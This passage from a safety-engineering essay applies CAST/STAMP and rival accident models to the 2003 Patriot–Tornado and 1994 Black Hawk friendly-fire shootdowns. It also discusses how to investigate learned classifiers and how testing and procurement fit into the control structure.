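| Air operations centre | Saudi Arabia | Air operations, airspace coordination and tactical control of all air defence |
| Land command | Camp Doha, Kuwait | Operational command of the US Army's ground-based air defence |
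| RAF air wing | Ali Al Salem, Kuwait | Combat missions and aircraft maintenance |
| Patriot battalion headquarters | Camp Doha, according to McCarthy | Coordination of the Patriot batteries in the area |
| Tornado crew | In flight | Flying the mission and identifying themselves |
| Patriot crew | The battery's control station | Identifying tracks and deciding whether to fire |

The battery came under two commands. The air centre had tactical control of air defence and planned the aircraft routes, while the land command had operational command of the batteries. Each had liaison staff to keep it informed about the other.

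The battery should have received orders and information from its battalion over voice and data links. But its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. It had no data link of its own and no wider picture of the air traffic. In the two official accounts, the only direct communication between the battery and the Tornado was the IFF signal, which the Tornado did not answer.

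The thesis leaves out the manufacturers and the officials who bought the equipment. This is a serious omission because the software's broad criteria and the missing cockpit warning both came from design.

### Step 3: why each controller acted as it did

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once we know an outcome, to see it as more predictable than it was. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare point out that saying what people should have done does not explain what they did. The analyst has to consider why their actions made sense to them at the time. The notes suggest looking at conflicting goals, unwritten rules, demands on attention, the organisation around the person, and the difference between the information that was available and what the person could observe.

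The board concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew could not know that, and waiting might have killed them if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile.

**The Patriot crew** had to protect ground troops from missile attack, and their rules of engagement also allowed them to fire in self-defence. They believed a missile was coming at them because their display showed one and the track returned no IFF response. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had focused on generic threats rather than on Iraq's weapons or on recognising false alarms. Somebody in the coalition knew that Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem, but this crew could not see that information. The board found that they had followed the rules.

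**The Patriot software** had to classify tracks quickly enough for the crew to respond. Its criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's flight profile met them when it began its descent. Broad criteria are reasonable for equipment that an army deploys worldwide, since narrow ones might miss an unfamiliar missile. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter in this war, based on the known threat from Iraq.

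One of the criteria for classifying the track as a missile was the lack of an IFF reply, so the missing reply had already helped produce the missile symbol by the time the crew considered it. Anyone who took it as separate confirmation was counting the same fact twice. An analyst would make a similar mistake by treating a model's agreement with a target record as confirmation when the model had copied that record.

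**The Tornado crew** had to follow the published route and make their aircraft identifiable to others. They believed their IFF was working, because it had passed its ground check, the switches were in the right positions and no warning had appeared. There were procedures for returning with a failed IFF, but the crew could use them only if they knew it had failed. The board also found the instructions on flying without IFF misleading. McCarthy reports this finding but does not analyse it himself, perhaps because this crew had no reason to consult those instructions.

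**The RAF air wing** believed that a ground check of Mode 4 was enough, and existing procedures required no more. An RAF missile unit regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft, but it did not report ZG710 or log a fault. McCarthy infers from this that the check apparently did not happen. It may equally be that the Tornado's IFF answered at take-off and lost power later. To find out more, an investigator could ask what the unit normally wrote down when an aircraft answered correctly.

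**The Patriot battalion** let the battery operate without its communications equipment. McCarthy describes this as a conscious decision, made because troops would otherwise have gone without the battery's protection until the equipment arrived. He suggests that the battalion may have believed IFF would be enough to identify friendly aircraft. He also argues that the battalion could have sent narrower missile criteria over the radio relay for the crew to enter by hand. That was possible, but neither official report says that anyone at the battalion knew before the accident that the criteria were too broad.

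**The airspace planners** had to keep aircraft out of danger from their own side's weapons. According to the board, the Tornado might have taken a different route if the procedures had accounted for the batteries' positions and the likely arcs of their missiles. McCarthy's table for the air centre lists this flaw but gives no context or process model, so it does not explain why the procedures made sense to the people who wrote them. The analysis needs to establish the reason because the remedy depends on it. The planners may have assumed that IFF would protect returning aircraft, in which case IFF needs better checks, or they may not have known where this battery was, in which case planners need better information about batteries.

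**The higher commands** set the policies on IFF, airspace and missile classification. McCarthy infers that the combined headquarters considered ground checks of IFF adequate. He says it is unclear why the liaison staff did not make the air and land commands coordinate better. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, wrote in its 2005 summary report on Patriot that the coalition was worried about chemical warheads and wanted Patriot to defend large areas. A commander with that concern would rather have a battery with poor communications than no battery.

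The explanations have less evidence behind them at the higher levels of the control structure. McCarthy had a good account of what the two crews saw, because the board had collected witness statements and recorder data and its summary concentrates on the crews. He had no interviews with the planners or commanders, and some of the beliefs he attributes to the higher levels are guesses. These are best treated as questions for an investigator to ask the planners and commanders.

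### False alarms among 41,000 friendly flights

The crew's trust in the software would have been sensible in the war the Army had prepared for. The Defense Science Board describes Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic, a design needed for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles during 30 days of operations, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

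With so many friendly aircraft, even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. If N is the number of friendly flights, r the probability that the software labels a friendly flight as a missile, and M the number of real missiles, and if every real missile sets off an alarm, then

share of alarms that are false = N × r / (N × r + M).

The Board does not give a value for r, so the rates in the table are assumptions. The third column uses the nine ballistic missiles. But the Tornado's alarm was for an anti-radiation missile, and the Board does not say how many of those Iraq fired, so the last column uses an assumed count of one.

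| Assumed rate of misclassification | False alarms in 41,000 flights | Share false with 9 real missiles | Share false with 1 real missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 flights | 41 | 82% | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 flights | 4.1 | 31% | 80% |
| 1 in 100,000 flights | 0.41 | 4% | 29% |

If Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles, every alarm for one was false, however good the software was. The Board's summary mentions only one attack on a Patriot battery, by a US aircraft whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one.

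Now suppose the software faces 900 missiles and 100 friendly flights, and mislabels one friendly flight in 1,000. It would produce an average of 0.1 false alarms alongside 900 true ones. With the same software and error rate, "trust the system" would be good advice in this case even though it was poor advice over Kuwait.

The Board's figures also give the share of Patriot engagements that were against friendly aircraft, without an assumed rate. Patriot units fired at friendly aircraft in two incidents, killing three crew members. With the nine missile engagements, the total is 11, so 18% were against friendly aircraft. The software's share of false alarms could have been higher, because this count leaves out any that a crew recognised in time.

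Counting flights may also understate the problem. The Board estimates that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If 60 units had each seen all 41,000 flights once, they would have made 2.46 million observations. An assumed error rate of one in 100,000 observations would then produce about 25 false alarms.

The Patriot system misclassified the Tornado because the aircraft did not answer the IFF signal and its flight profile matched a missile's. Both conditions were necessary. If we assume that 2% of flights do not answer and that 5% of those match the profile, the system misclassifies 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 of flights, or one in 1,000. Halving either percentage would halve the false alarms. Commanders could therefore reduce them by repairing IFF equipment, tightening the criteria, or routing aircraft so that fewer of them descend towards a battery.

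### Step 4: flaws in the structure as a whole

Step 3 produces a list of people and machines that each did something reasonable, and Step 4 examines how their actions together led to the accident. McCarthy finds three problems of communication and coordination, involving IFF checks and codes, the use of airspace, and the picture of air traffic available to the battery.

These problems were connected because almost every safeguard depended on the Tornado's IFF. The software used the IFF reply to tell aircraft from missiles, and the Patriot crew had little else to identify the track with. The battalion may have relied on IFF when it let the battery work alone. Under the air procedures, the Tornado followed its normal route because its crew thought their IFF was working. A chart of the safeguards would have shown several layers of protection, but they all failed when one transponder did not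 reply.

Mode 4 was also known to be unreliable. The Defense Science Board says that Mode 4 performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and that the Board remained puzzled why the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. Criticising that inaction avoids hindsight bias because the evidence existed before the war. An analyst can test any criticism of a controller by asking whether the information was available at the time and whether it had reached someone who could act on it.

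CAST also covers how the structure changed before the accident. McCarthy identifies two changes: the Tornado's IFF failed, and the battery started work without its usual links. The first was apparently an equipment fault, and the second was a decision about a late shipment. This description fits the evidence and is simpler than McCarthy's, which presents both changes as examples of a natural drift towards higher risk. The second change is more useful to investigators because whoever made the decision could have attached conditions to it. For example, the battalion could have required a battery without a data link to receive the day's IFF codes and a list of returning flights by radio before it was allowed to fire in self-defence.

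McCarthy argues that the voice relay was too slow for anyone to consult the battalion within the minute available. But the delay would hardly have mattered for a warning sent earlier. A message at 2330 that friendly aircraft would descend towards Ali Al Salem over the next half hour would have given the crew a reason to doubt the symbol.

### Step 5: recommendations

The British board made 12 recommendations, five of which appear in the Ministry's summary. They include research into how the Tornado's IFF fails and closer coordination between airspace planners and those who run operations. The head of RAF Strike Command added three more, including that every aircraft should exchange an IFF signal with a controlling authority after take-off and that the cockpit warning should work for every type of IFF failure.

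McCarthy makes nine recommendations, several of which repeat or extend these. The most original is to have an independent source check the IFF codes. If the ground crew load the wrong codes and test the equipment with those same codes, the test succeeds even though the aircraft cannot identify itself to others. He also recommends repeating the IFF check in flight, for example whenever a new authority takes control of the aircraft, and investigating why no unit reported the lack of an IFF response from ZG710 during the mission.

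Other recommendations are not yet specific enough to test. McCarthy says the missile criteria should be "neither too broad nor too narrow". A testable constraint would require the Army to run recordings of friendly flights and the known paths of Iraqi missiles through the software before deployment, and would set a maximum number of false alarms and a maximum number of missed missiles. The Army would still have to decide how many missed missiles it would accept to avoid one false alarm.

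He also wants crews to learn to identify targets independently of the software and to override its mistakes. The Defense Science Board similarly recommends more oversight and control by operators. But this crew had about a minute to decide, the Tornado's flight profile matched a missile's, and they could not see the wider air traffic. Training could have made them more sceptical, but it would not have given them a way to check whether their doubt was justified. The Board's proposal is stronger because it also includes changes to the displays and software and better sharing of information between air defence systems.

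McCarthy's thesis gives too little attention to the rules of engagement. The board named them as a contributory factor because they were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the software had classified as a missile. McCarthy treats the rules as part of the crew's context and does not ask who wrote them, what attacks the writers had in mind, or what feedback would have shown the writers that the rules were unsafe. In a control structure, the rules are a control action from a higher level, so they deserve the same analysis as the crew's decision to fire.

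Somebody also has to check that the changes are made. The board asked British liaison officers at US Central Command to follow up on the American response to its report. That gave Britain some feedback about equipment it did not control.

McCarthy worked alone, but CAST seems to work better in a group. *Investigation of the Use of Causal Analysis Based on System Theory* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial with staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Groups of two to five people analysed two real events with help from an expert, then compared their results with the official investigations. The participants noted that most of their findings were not in the official results, and teams of about four or more were the most consistent. The trial did not test whether the extra findings would have prevented later accidents. Even so, a Patriot operator, a Tornado navigator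 and an airspace planner working together could have answered some of the questions McCarthy had to leave open.

### When a learned component took part

Investigators of the Tornado accident could examine the criteria in the Patriot computer and see that the aircraft's descent met them. If the classifier had been a neural network, they would have had no criteria to read. CAST's five steps would still apply, but the investigators would need different evidence to explain what the network did.

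Sometimes the explanation lies in decisions people made during development. Walsh and Schulker, of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, applied CAST to a health-care program that scored patients to decide who should receive extra care. It automatically enrolled those above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to doctors. Black patients in the program were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score, which suggested that others who needed extra care were not receiving it.

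Walsh and Schulker traced this to the developers' decision to train the model to predict future insurance costs as a stand-in for medical need, although some groups use essential medical services less than they need to. The developers knew too little about the medical and social context, had no better measure of need, and received no feedback on how the model performed in use. The administrators had approved a model whose workings they could not see. The doctors trusted it and showed a similar bias when they assigned patients themselves. Walsh and Schulker therefore warned that giving doctors the final decision would help only if the doctors did not share the model's bias.

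The harm showed up as a pattern across many patients, so this analysis did not require reconstructing any individual output. Military accidents often involve one output at one moment. If an army replaced Patriot's written criteria with a trained classifier and the same accident happened again, the investigators would need the following.

| Evidence | What it would establish | Counterpart in the Tornado case |
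|---|---|---|
| The inputs, with their times | What information the classifier received | Data recorders in the aircraft and the battery |
| The output, its score and the display | What the crew saw | The missile symbol |
| The exact version of the model, its alarm threshold and the code around it | Which classifier to examine | The criteria programmed into the computer |
| The training data, the labels and the training objective | What the classifier had learned from | The worldwide range of missiles behind the criteria |
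| A copy that the investigators can run | How the output changes when the inputs change | None needed, since people could read the criteria |

The last item replaces reading the rules. The investigators first feed the recorded inputs into the preserved model to check that it reproduces the original output. If the battery recorded a score of 0.91 and the replay gives 0.62, they have the wrong version of the model, an incomplete recording or a difference in the surrounding software. They should start changing the inputs only after the scores match.

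In this invented example, any score above 0.80 produces a missile symbol.

| Change to the recorded track | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.91 |
| The aircraft answers the IFF signal | 0.08 |
| The aircraft flies level instead of descending | 0.35 |
| The aircraft heads 20 degrees away from the battery | 0.88 |

In the replay, the alarm depended on both the missing reply and the descent. The heading made little difference, although a crew would probably think it mattered that a missile was coming straight at them. This mismatch between the crew's mental model and the classifier is a finding because the crew could misjudge when to trust the symbol.

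The investigators would then examine the training data. Suppose they find 3,000 missile tracks that descend without an IFF reply, but only 12 such tracks from friendly aircraft. The classifier would have had few examples from which to learn that a friendly aircraft can produce this kind of track. The investigators could train a new copy with more of these friendly tracks and see whether its score for the Tornado falls. If it does, the shortage of examples becomes a more likely cause, though other changes during training could also have lowered the score.

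A CAST analyst would next ask why the developers had only 12 examples. Perhaps their recordings came from peacetime exercises in which aircraft with a broken IFF had to stay on the ground. Using those recordings would have seemed sensible, but this safety rule would have excluded the cases the developers most needed. In that case, the recommendation would cover both the classifier and how the army collects data and tells developers about equipment faults.

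Replays that change one input at a time can miss an effect that appears only when two inputs change together. An altered track may also describe a flight that no aircraft could make, and the model's response is then weak evidence of how it would respond to real flights. If the component is a language model, investigators can ask it why it gave an answer, but its reply is newly generated text, not a record of the calculation that produced the original answer. Investigators would have to test that explanation against replays, like any other hypothesis.

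Hindsight bias can affect the repair as well as the investigation. Developers who add the accident to the training data can easily produce a model that classifies that one track correctly but now raises alarms so rarely that it misses real missiles.

All of this depends on deciding, before any accident, what to record. Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat has six cameras that each produce 5 megabytes a second. A ten-hour mission would generate 1.08 terabytes of video, but the last 30 minutes would take up only 54 gigabytes, so keeping only those may be a reasonable compromise. The boat should still keep small items such as equipment status, commands and the model's scores for the whole mission, because a fault can begin long before the accident, just as ZG710's IFF may have been silent since take-off.

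Because the boat has no crew, these records may also be the only evidence of what happened on board. Its designers need a recorder that can survive a sinking, or a way to send the most important data to shore during the mission. In war they must also protect the recorder from capture, but erasing it would destroy the data their own side needs to find out why the boat was lost.

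## The same shootdowns under other accident models

A long list of causes is weak evidence for an accident model, because an investigator who keeps looking will keep finding more. Comparing how several models explain the same accident is more informative, and the 1994 shootdown over northern Iraq is well suited to such a comparison. In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey note that two years of inquiries produced no single cause, and that one Air Force official put the number of mistakes at more than 130.

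### The morning of 14 April 1994

After the 1991 Gulf War, a coalition kept Iraqi aircraft out of the north of the country to protect Kurdish refugees. US Air Force fighters patrolled this no-fly zone, and US Army Black Hawk helicopters carried people and supplies to the towns inside it. An AWACS aircraft, a combined radar station and control tower in the air, was supposed to track and direct both. The events were:

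1. Two Black Hawks entered the zone at 09:21, reported to the AWACS and landed at Zakhu, a town just inside it. Their radar and IFF returns faded from the AWACS screens.
2. The helicopters took off again and told a controller on the AWACS that they were heading for "Lima", a code name for a town deep in the zone. The controller did not know the code and did not look it up.
3. About an hour after the helicopters had first entered, two F-15s arrived to check the zone for hostile aircraft. The helicopters were now among mountains. Their returns faded again, and the "H" that marked them as helicopters disappeared from the screens.
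4. The lead F-15 pilot picked up a low, slow contact. It did not answer in IFF Mode I. In Mode IV it gave the right answer for one second and then none. The AWACS crew first reported nothing at that position, then a radar return, but never said that it might be friendly.
5. The pilot flew past, took the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman replied "tally two". He later testified that he only meant he could see two helicopters, but the lead pilot took it as confirmation.
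6. Each F-15 shot down one helicopter, and all 26 people aboard died.

### The STAMP analysis

Leveson and her co-authors start with the aircraft and work upwards, looking at each level for a safety constraint that nobody enforced and why. The F-15 pilots had little training in recognising Army helicopters. The Army had supplied photographs taken from the ground, and none showed a Black Hawk with the extra fuel tanks these two carried. The AWACS crew were working together for the first time and disagreed about who tracked unidentified aircraft inside the zone. Two instructors had come along to help, but one was on a break and the other was napping.

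The operation's commander believed, with good reason, that the Army and the Air Force were coordinating their flights. He often flew in the Black Hawks as a passenger, and it seemed to him that the AWACS was following them. He also flew F-16s, and because the F-16 pilots' briefings included the helicopters' schedule, he assumed that every squadron received it. Leveson explains that F-16 staff officers collected the schedule themselves because their aircraft sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The F-15 squadron across the street did not, so the commander's feedback, though accurate, came from the one place where staff had already corrected the problem.

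The repair was necessary because, when the mission changed in 1991, the task force abolished the post that linked the two services' headquarters and did not reassign its work. Leveson recommends recording the assumptions behind each safety control, checking them before any such change, and auditing for unplanned changes. After the accident, the forces adopted more specific remedies. They required a positive Mode IV check before an aircraft entered the zone, put new radios in the Black Hawks, and had AWACS controllers regularly broadcast the positions of friendly helicopters.

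Leveson does not analyse how the design of the AWACS screens may have misled the controllers, although she calls such an analysis important. She also does not rank the causes, so a commander who could make only three changes would get little help in choosing them.

STAMP also gets some credit that belongs to Joan Piper, the mother of one of the victims. She brought to light the helicopters' exemption from changing radio frequency, which she learned of by attending the hearings and the trial. The official report, a review by congressional auditors and the best-known book on the accident all leave it out. Leveson rightly takes this omission as evidence that investigators must examine the higher levels of control. But Piper did not need an accident model to find the exemption, although STAMP helps to explain why it mattered.

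### Practical drift

That best-known book is Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000), which began as a doctoral dissertation. Snook's central idea is practical drift, in which people gradually move from written procedure to ways of working that better suit their own jobs. The AWACS handovers fit this description. One controller was supposed to pass each aircraft to another when it entered the zone. Helicopters usually went only as far as Zakhu, so two handovers within a few minutes seemed a waste of effort, and crews stopped making them, which worked until the day the helicopters flew beyond Zakhu.

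Leveson gives much the same account of that process but rejects some of Snook's other explanations. Snook attributes the missed handover partly to a broken computer terminal, which had forced the two controllers to sit apart. Leveson replies that controllers did not hand over helicopters even when they sat side by side. She is also not convinced that the crew coordinated badly because they had never trained as a team, since experienced controllers and instructors were just as confused about helicopters. She and her co-authors had offered that as a possible explanation in the earlier paper. Both analyses used the same model, so the model did not determine which explanation to believe.

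Snook found that for at least two years the Air Force had issued two versions of its daily flying orders. The version that reached the Army helicopter pilots omitted the instruction to change their Mode I code on entering the zone. Drift cannot account for the wrong code, because the pilots gave it by following their written orders exactly.

The remedy for drift is to compare practice with procedure regularly and decide which to change. Ordering everyone to follow the rules might have restored the handovers, but it would have left the helicopters using the wrong code.

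### The EAST network analysis

Rafferty, Stanton and Walker (2009), in *Fratricide*, applied the human-factors method EAST (Event Analysis for Systemic Teamwork). Analysts break an event into tasks, separate teamwork from individual work, and draw networks of who communicated with whom and who knew what. The researchers wanted to find out whether they could use EAST to examine five suspected causes of friendly fire: poor communication, cooperation, coordination and situation awareness, and faulty schemata. A schema is a standing expectation that affects what people look for and how they interpret what they find.

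They classed 61% of the tasks as teamwork and gave coordination an average score of about 1.9 out of 3. They suggest that low coordination may have contributed to the accident. But they scored only the accident flight, and without scores from similar flights that ended safely, nobody can tell whether 1.9 is low. The counts also depend on the technique. The analysis lists 41 communications in one part and 161 transmissions in another, and the paper does not reconcile them.

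A more revealing network measure scores how much each of 13 people or offices contributed to communication. The Air Force headquarters scored 3.5, while the joint operations centre, whose job was to pass information between the services, tied for the lowest score at 0.167. This fits Leveson's account of schedules that reached the centre but were not passed on.

The most useful result concerns the F-15 pilots' expectation that no friendly aircraft were in the area. They knew that a Black Hawk flight might take place that day, but policy barred other aircraft from entering before their sweep. The flight schedule, the briefing, the AWACS crew's replies, the missing IFF response and the visual pass then all seemed to confirm this expectation. Rafferty and colleagues conclude that only strong contrary evidence would have changed the pilots' minds, and none arrived. This helps to explain how an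 experienced pilot could mistake a Black Hawk for a Hind.

The paper proposes no remedies. The obvious one is to give fighter pilots the helicopters' routes before take-off and warn them explicitly when a friendly flight is in the zone. The paper also does not explain why this information never reached the pilots. That explanation requires the history of the abolished post.

| Account | Main causes found | Main omissions | Remedy that follows |
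|---|---|---|---|
| STAMP | Missing coordination between the services, and misleading feedback to the commander | The design of the AWACS screens; any ranking of the causes | Check safety controls before each change and audit them afterwards |
| Practical drift | Local shortcuts that worked until the situation changed | The radio exemption | Compare practice with procedure and correct whichever is wrong |
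| EAST | An expectation that each new piece of information strengthened | The decisions that kept information from the pilots | Give pilots the helicopters' routes and explicit warnings |

These accounts share sources, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Leveson used Snook's book, and Rafferty and colleagues used Leveson's work. All the accounts also depend on testimony from people who faced possible criminal charges.

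### AcciMap and HFACS

AcciMap is one of two other methods that often appear alongside STAMP in accident research. It comes from Jens Rasmussen's work and is a diagram with layers for government, regulators, management, staff and equipment. Analysts place each decision or event in its layer and draw arrows to its effects. For the Black Hawk shootdown, arrows could run from the change of mission in 1991 to the abolished post, then to the missing schedule and the pilots' expectation.

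HFACS (Human Factors Analysis and Classification System) is a fixed list of categories at four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions behind them, supervision and organisational influences. The US military uses it to investigate aviation accidents. Because every investigator chooses from the same list, an air force can count how often a category appears across hundreds of accidents, which is difficult with STAMP diagrams drawn separately for each case. But a category such as "organisational influences" poorly describes two sets of orders that each made sense alone and conflicted only when Army and Air Force crews met.

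Published comparisons mostly apply several methods to a single accident. Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter (2012), in *Systems-based accident analysis methods*, used AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP to analyse the drowning of six students and their teacher in a New Zealand gorge, and found that the results differed significantly. Underwood and Waterson (2014), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, analysed a British train derailment with AcciMap, STAMP and an Australian investigation model based, like HFACS, on the "Swiss cheese" picture of accidents passing through holes in successive defences. They judged that all three took a systems approach, but that STAMP expressed systems theory most clearly and the other two presented their findings more concisely.

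Neither accident was military, and the comparisons cannot show which method prevents more accidents. They are, however, evidence against the claim that only STAMP can help an investigator find causes beyond the operator's mistake.

### Whether accidents can be designed away

Every account so far assumes that a better organisation could have prevented the shootdown, but in *Normal Accidents* (1984) the sociologist Charles Perrow denied this for systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw, and in a tightly coupled one, a disturbance spreads before anyone can stop it. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, describes the resulting dilemma. Tight coupling requires central authority because small faults grow quickly, but complexity requires people on the spot to decide because only they understand what is happening. An organisation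 cannot fully do both, so some accidents are unavoidable.

A rival school studies what it calls high reliability organisations, such as the US Navy's nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers, which have excellent safety records despite their complex and dangerous equipment. Its researchers credit these records to deference to experienced operators, willingness to learn from failure, and authority that can move up or down the ranks as the situation requires.

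In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson and three colleagues argue that both schools confuse reliability with safety, and that Perrow is too pessimistic and the high reliability school too optimistic. Leveson agrees that adding backups can contribute to accidents by making a system more complicated. But engineers have other options, including a simpler design or a rule that gives people more time.

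The Black Hawk case supports her on coupling. The rules of engagement were meant to slow confrontations down, and they required the pilots to report an unidentified aircraft to an officer aboard the AWACS, who would provide guidance. There was time to ask, because slow helicopters posed almost no threat to an F-15. The lead pilot acted before anyone could intervene, so the tight coupling came from his haste and not from the technology. Perrow's argument is stronger for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because they had only about a minute and no rule could have given them much longer.

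He can also reply that each new safeguard adds complexity because it gives people another thing to coordinate, and the instructors resting in the back of the AWACS were themselves a safeguard. The case is awkward for the high reliability school because experienced crews had adapted the handover procedure with good results for a long time, and those results gave them no sign that the procedure had become dangerous.

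Part of the dispute between Perrow and Leveson disappears once "unavoidable" refers to a specific period. If an accident has a constant probability p each year, the probability of at least one in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 2%, that is 45% over 30 years. If better design lowers p to 0.2%, it falls to about 6%. Perrow's claim that the risk never reaches zero would then be compatible with Leveson's claim that design makes a large difference. Whether designers can achieve such a reduction in the most complex systems remains in dispute, and a handful of accident analyses cannot settle it.

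### Accidents that begin in software development

Ding, a political scientist, thinks both schools concentrate on what military organisations do with software once they have it, and neglect the years in which officials write the requirements and contractors build it. He blames the "waterfall" model, in which developers settle the requirements, then design, build and test in sequence. Operators try the system near the end, when changing it is expensive. As a result, screens can be confusing, developers can miss how people will use the system, and known faults can remain.

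He tests this on three accidents and one success.

| Case | What Ding traces to development | What else may explain it |
|---|---|---|
| USS *Vincennes* shoots down an Iranian airliner, 1988; 290 die | The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to work it out from successive readings. An engineer had argued for an indicator. | The computer may have reassigned the airliner's track number to another aircraft. |
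| Patriot friendly fire, 2003 | Operators' feedback came too late to change how the system identified aircraft. | Crews were inexperienced, and overlapping radars created false tracks in one incident. |
| USS *John S. McCain* hits a tanker, 2017; 10 die | Touch-screen steering confused the crew, and the Navy had not consulted its own human-factors experts. | The crew were exhausted and poorly trained on the system. |
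| Kabul airlift, 2021 | Developers worked closely with users and fixed overloaded planning software within 12 hours. | The mission lasted only 17 days. |

Ding cites a finding, directly relevant to the Tornado shootdown, that operational tests had already shown Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in the operators' training. Better crew discipline could not have removed a fault the crew did not know about. The remedy is therefore to involve operators while engineers can still change the design.

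Ding counts three of Patriot's 12 engagements (25%) as friendly fire, while the Defense Science Board's figures imply 18%. The difference comes from an incident in which a Patriot only locked its radar on to an F-16, whose pilot then destroyed the radar.

The larger weakness is the choice of cases. The waterfall model was the normal way to develop military software, so most accidents would involve waterfall-developed systems even if the model did no harm. If 90% of systems were developed this way, for example, three accidents picked at random would all involve such systems 73% of the time (0.9³). Ding would need to compare accident rates between systems developed in different ways, and one successful airlift is not enough for that. He acknowledges that Kabul was a single mission in which a software fault would have had different consequences.

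Ding's argument fits within STAMP, because operators' experience is feedback that should pass from Leveson's hierarchy for operations to the one for development. Ding objects that this feedback comes too late. He draws on Leveson's work and directs his criticism at the other two schools. Yet the STAMP analyses of these shootdowns hardly examined development. Leveson says that hers deals mostly with operations, and McCarthy's analysis of the Tornado shootdown left out Patriot's manufacturers. An investigator who had read Ding would probably have asked why testers' warnings about anti-radiation missiles led to no change.

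Ding also predicts that systems built with early and repeated feedback from operators will have fewer accidents, a prediction that STAMP lacks. He also explains that the waterfall model survives because established contractors profit from it and senior procurement officials grew up with it. An analyst can include contractors and officials in a control structure, but the diagram will not show what they stand to lose from reform.

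Ding's theory explains less, however. It may help explain the problem with the AWACS screens, where the helicopters' symbol vanished just when the controllers needed it, but it explains little about the abolished post or the two sets of flying orders. Ding also doesn't recommend his remedy for every system. Citing Leveson, he warns that releasing software continuously without first specifying its requirements may be the wrong approach for systems such as nuclear command and control.

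## Procurement, testing and command as part of the control structure

Tests before the 2003 war had revealed the Patriot fault that contributed to the Tornado shootdown, but nobody acted on the results. To explain why, an analyst has to treat the organisations above the battery as controllers too. These organisations act through budgets, contracts, approvals and orders, and they learn what is happening mainly from reports. The four types of unsafe control action apply to them as well, although months may pass between a decision and its effect.

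The following is a simplified version of the American structure for a weapon with a learned component.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Passes laws and budgets; confirms senior commanders | Test and accident reports |
| Leaders of the Department of Defense | Issue policy; approve, refuse or waive reviews | Results of the reviews; a record of every waiver |
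| Programme office | Writes requirements and contracts; approves updates | Test results for the exact version; problem reports from users |
| Contractor | Designs the system; trains and retrains the model | Recordings from the field; failed tests |
| Test organisations | Set test conditions; stop unsafe tests | The designers' assumptions, training data and hazard analysis |
| Operational command | Decides where, when and in which mode units use the weapon | Known limits of the current version; incidents in other units |

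Test organisations control the test, since they set its conditions and can end a flight. Their reports are also feedback to the programme office, which decides what to do about a fault. The diagram should therefore name who must respond to a bad test result, and by when.

### A test stage between design and use

*Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2016), an MIT thesis supervised by Leveson, puts a test stage between the development and operation hierarchies of Leveson's general control structure. Montes was an Air Force major with a degree in flight-test engineering.

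In his model, each stage hands over documents as well as hardware. The designers give the testers the control structure, the STPA, the specifications and a list of behaviours that the designers could not predict. The testers correct the analysis and pass it to the units that will use the system, which keep it up to date. For example, if the designers assumed that a pilot would always have the wingman in sight, the testers could check this and the units would know that safety depends on it.

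Testers have to judge whether the design is safe for its intended use and keep the test itself safe. A test range adds control rooms, measuring equipment and airspace managers to the control structure, so Montes asks analysts to mark the UCAs that exist only because of the test. They should also mark the protections that exist only during the test, because a range controller who can call off a manoeuvre will not be there in combat.

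Montes lists 12 questions for deciding which organisations belong in the test stage. They include whether an organisation can impose schedule pressure, change or waive a test requirement, or ask for production to stop when problems arise. By these criteria, a budget office may belong in the diagram even if it never handles the aircraft.

Test pilots learn to fly like less experienced pilots when they assess how an aircraft handles, but Montes finds few other tasks for which testers can train to behave like novices. A novice's supervision of an autonomous aircraft is much harder to imitate than a novice's flying. A test report may therefore describe the aircraft accurately but give little feedback on how an ordinary crew will supervise it.

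Organisations can also use feedback to improve a constraint. In 2009 an F-22 fighter had a fatal accident at Edwards Air Force Base during a test involving steep dives. The test organisation first limited dive angles temporarily, then made the limits a standing rule. Testers later replaced them with a minimum "time safety margin", the number of seconds a pilot has left to pull out of a dive before hitting the ground. This constraint reflects the hazard more directly than dive angle does, because a steep dive may be safe at high altitude while a shallower one may be deadly near the ground.

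### Two unsafe organisational decisions

The first example concerns an update:

*The programme office approves the fielding of a retrained model before test results for that version arrive, when retraining has made the model break a safety constraint.*

In one loss scenario, the office believes that a good report on the previous version still applies, because the aircraft and the connections between its parts have not changed. In another, testing takes seven weeks but the contractor delivers a new version every four. After 28 weeks, the contractor has delivered seven versions and the testers have finished four. The office must then hold back updates or approve some without test results.

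The constraint is that every approval must name the exact version and the test report that covers it, and the old version must stay in service until that report arrives. Waiting can also be unsafe if the old version cannot recognise a new enemy missile. The office therefore needs an emergency procedure, such as allowing the update on a few closely supervised aircraft.

The second example concerns the way a unit uses a weapon:

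*The operational command lets a weapon choose its own targets when reviewers have approved it only for targets that an operator selects.*

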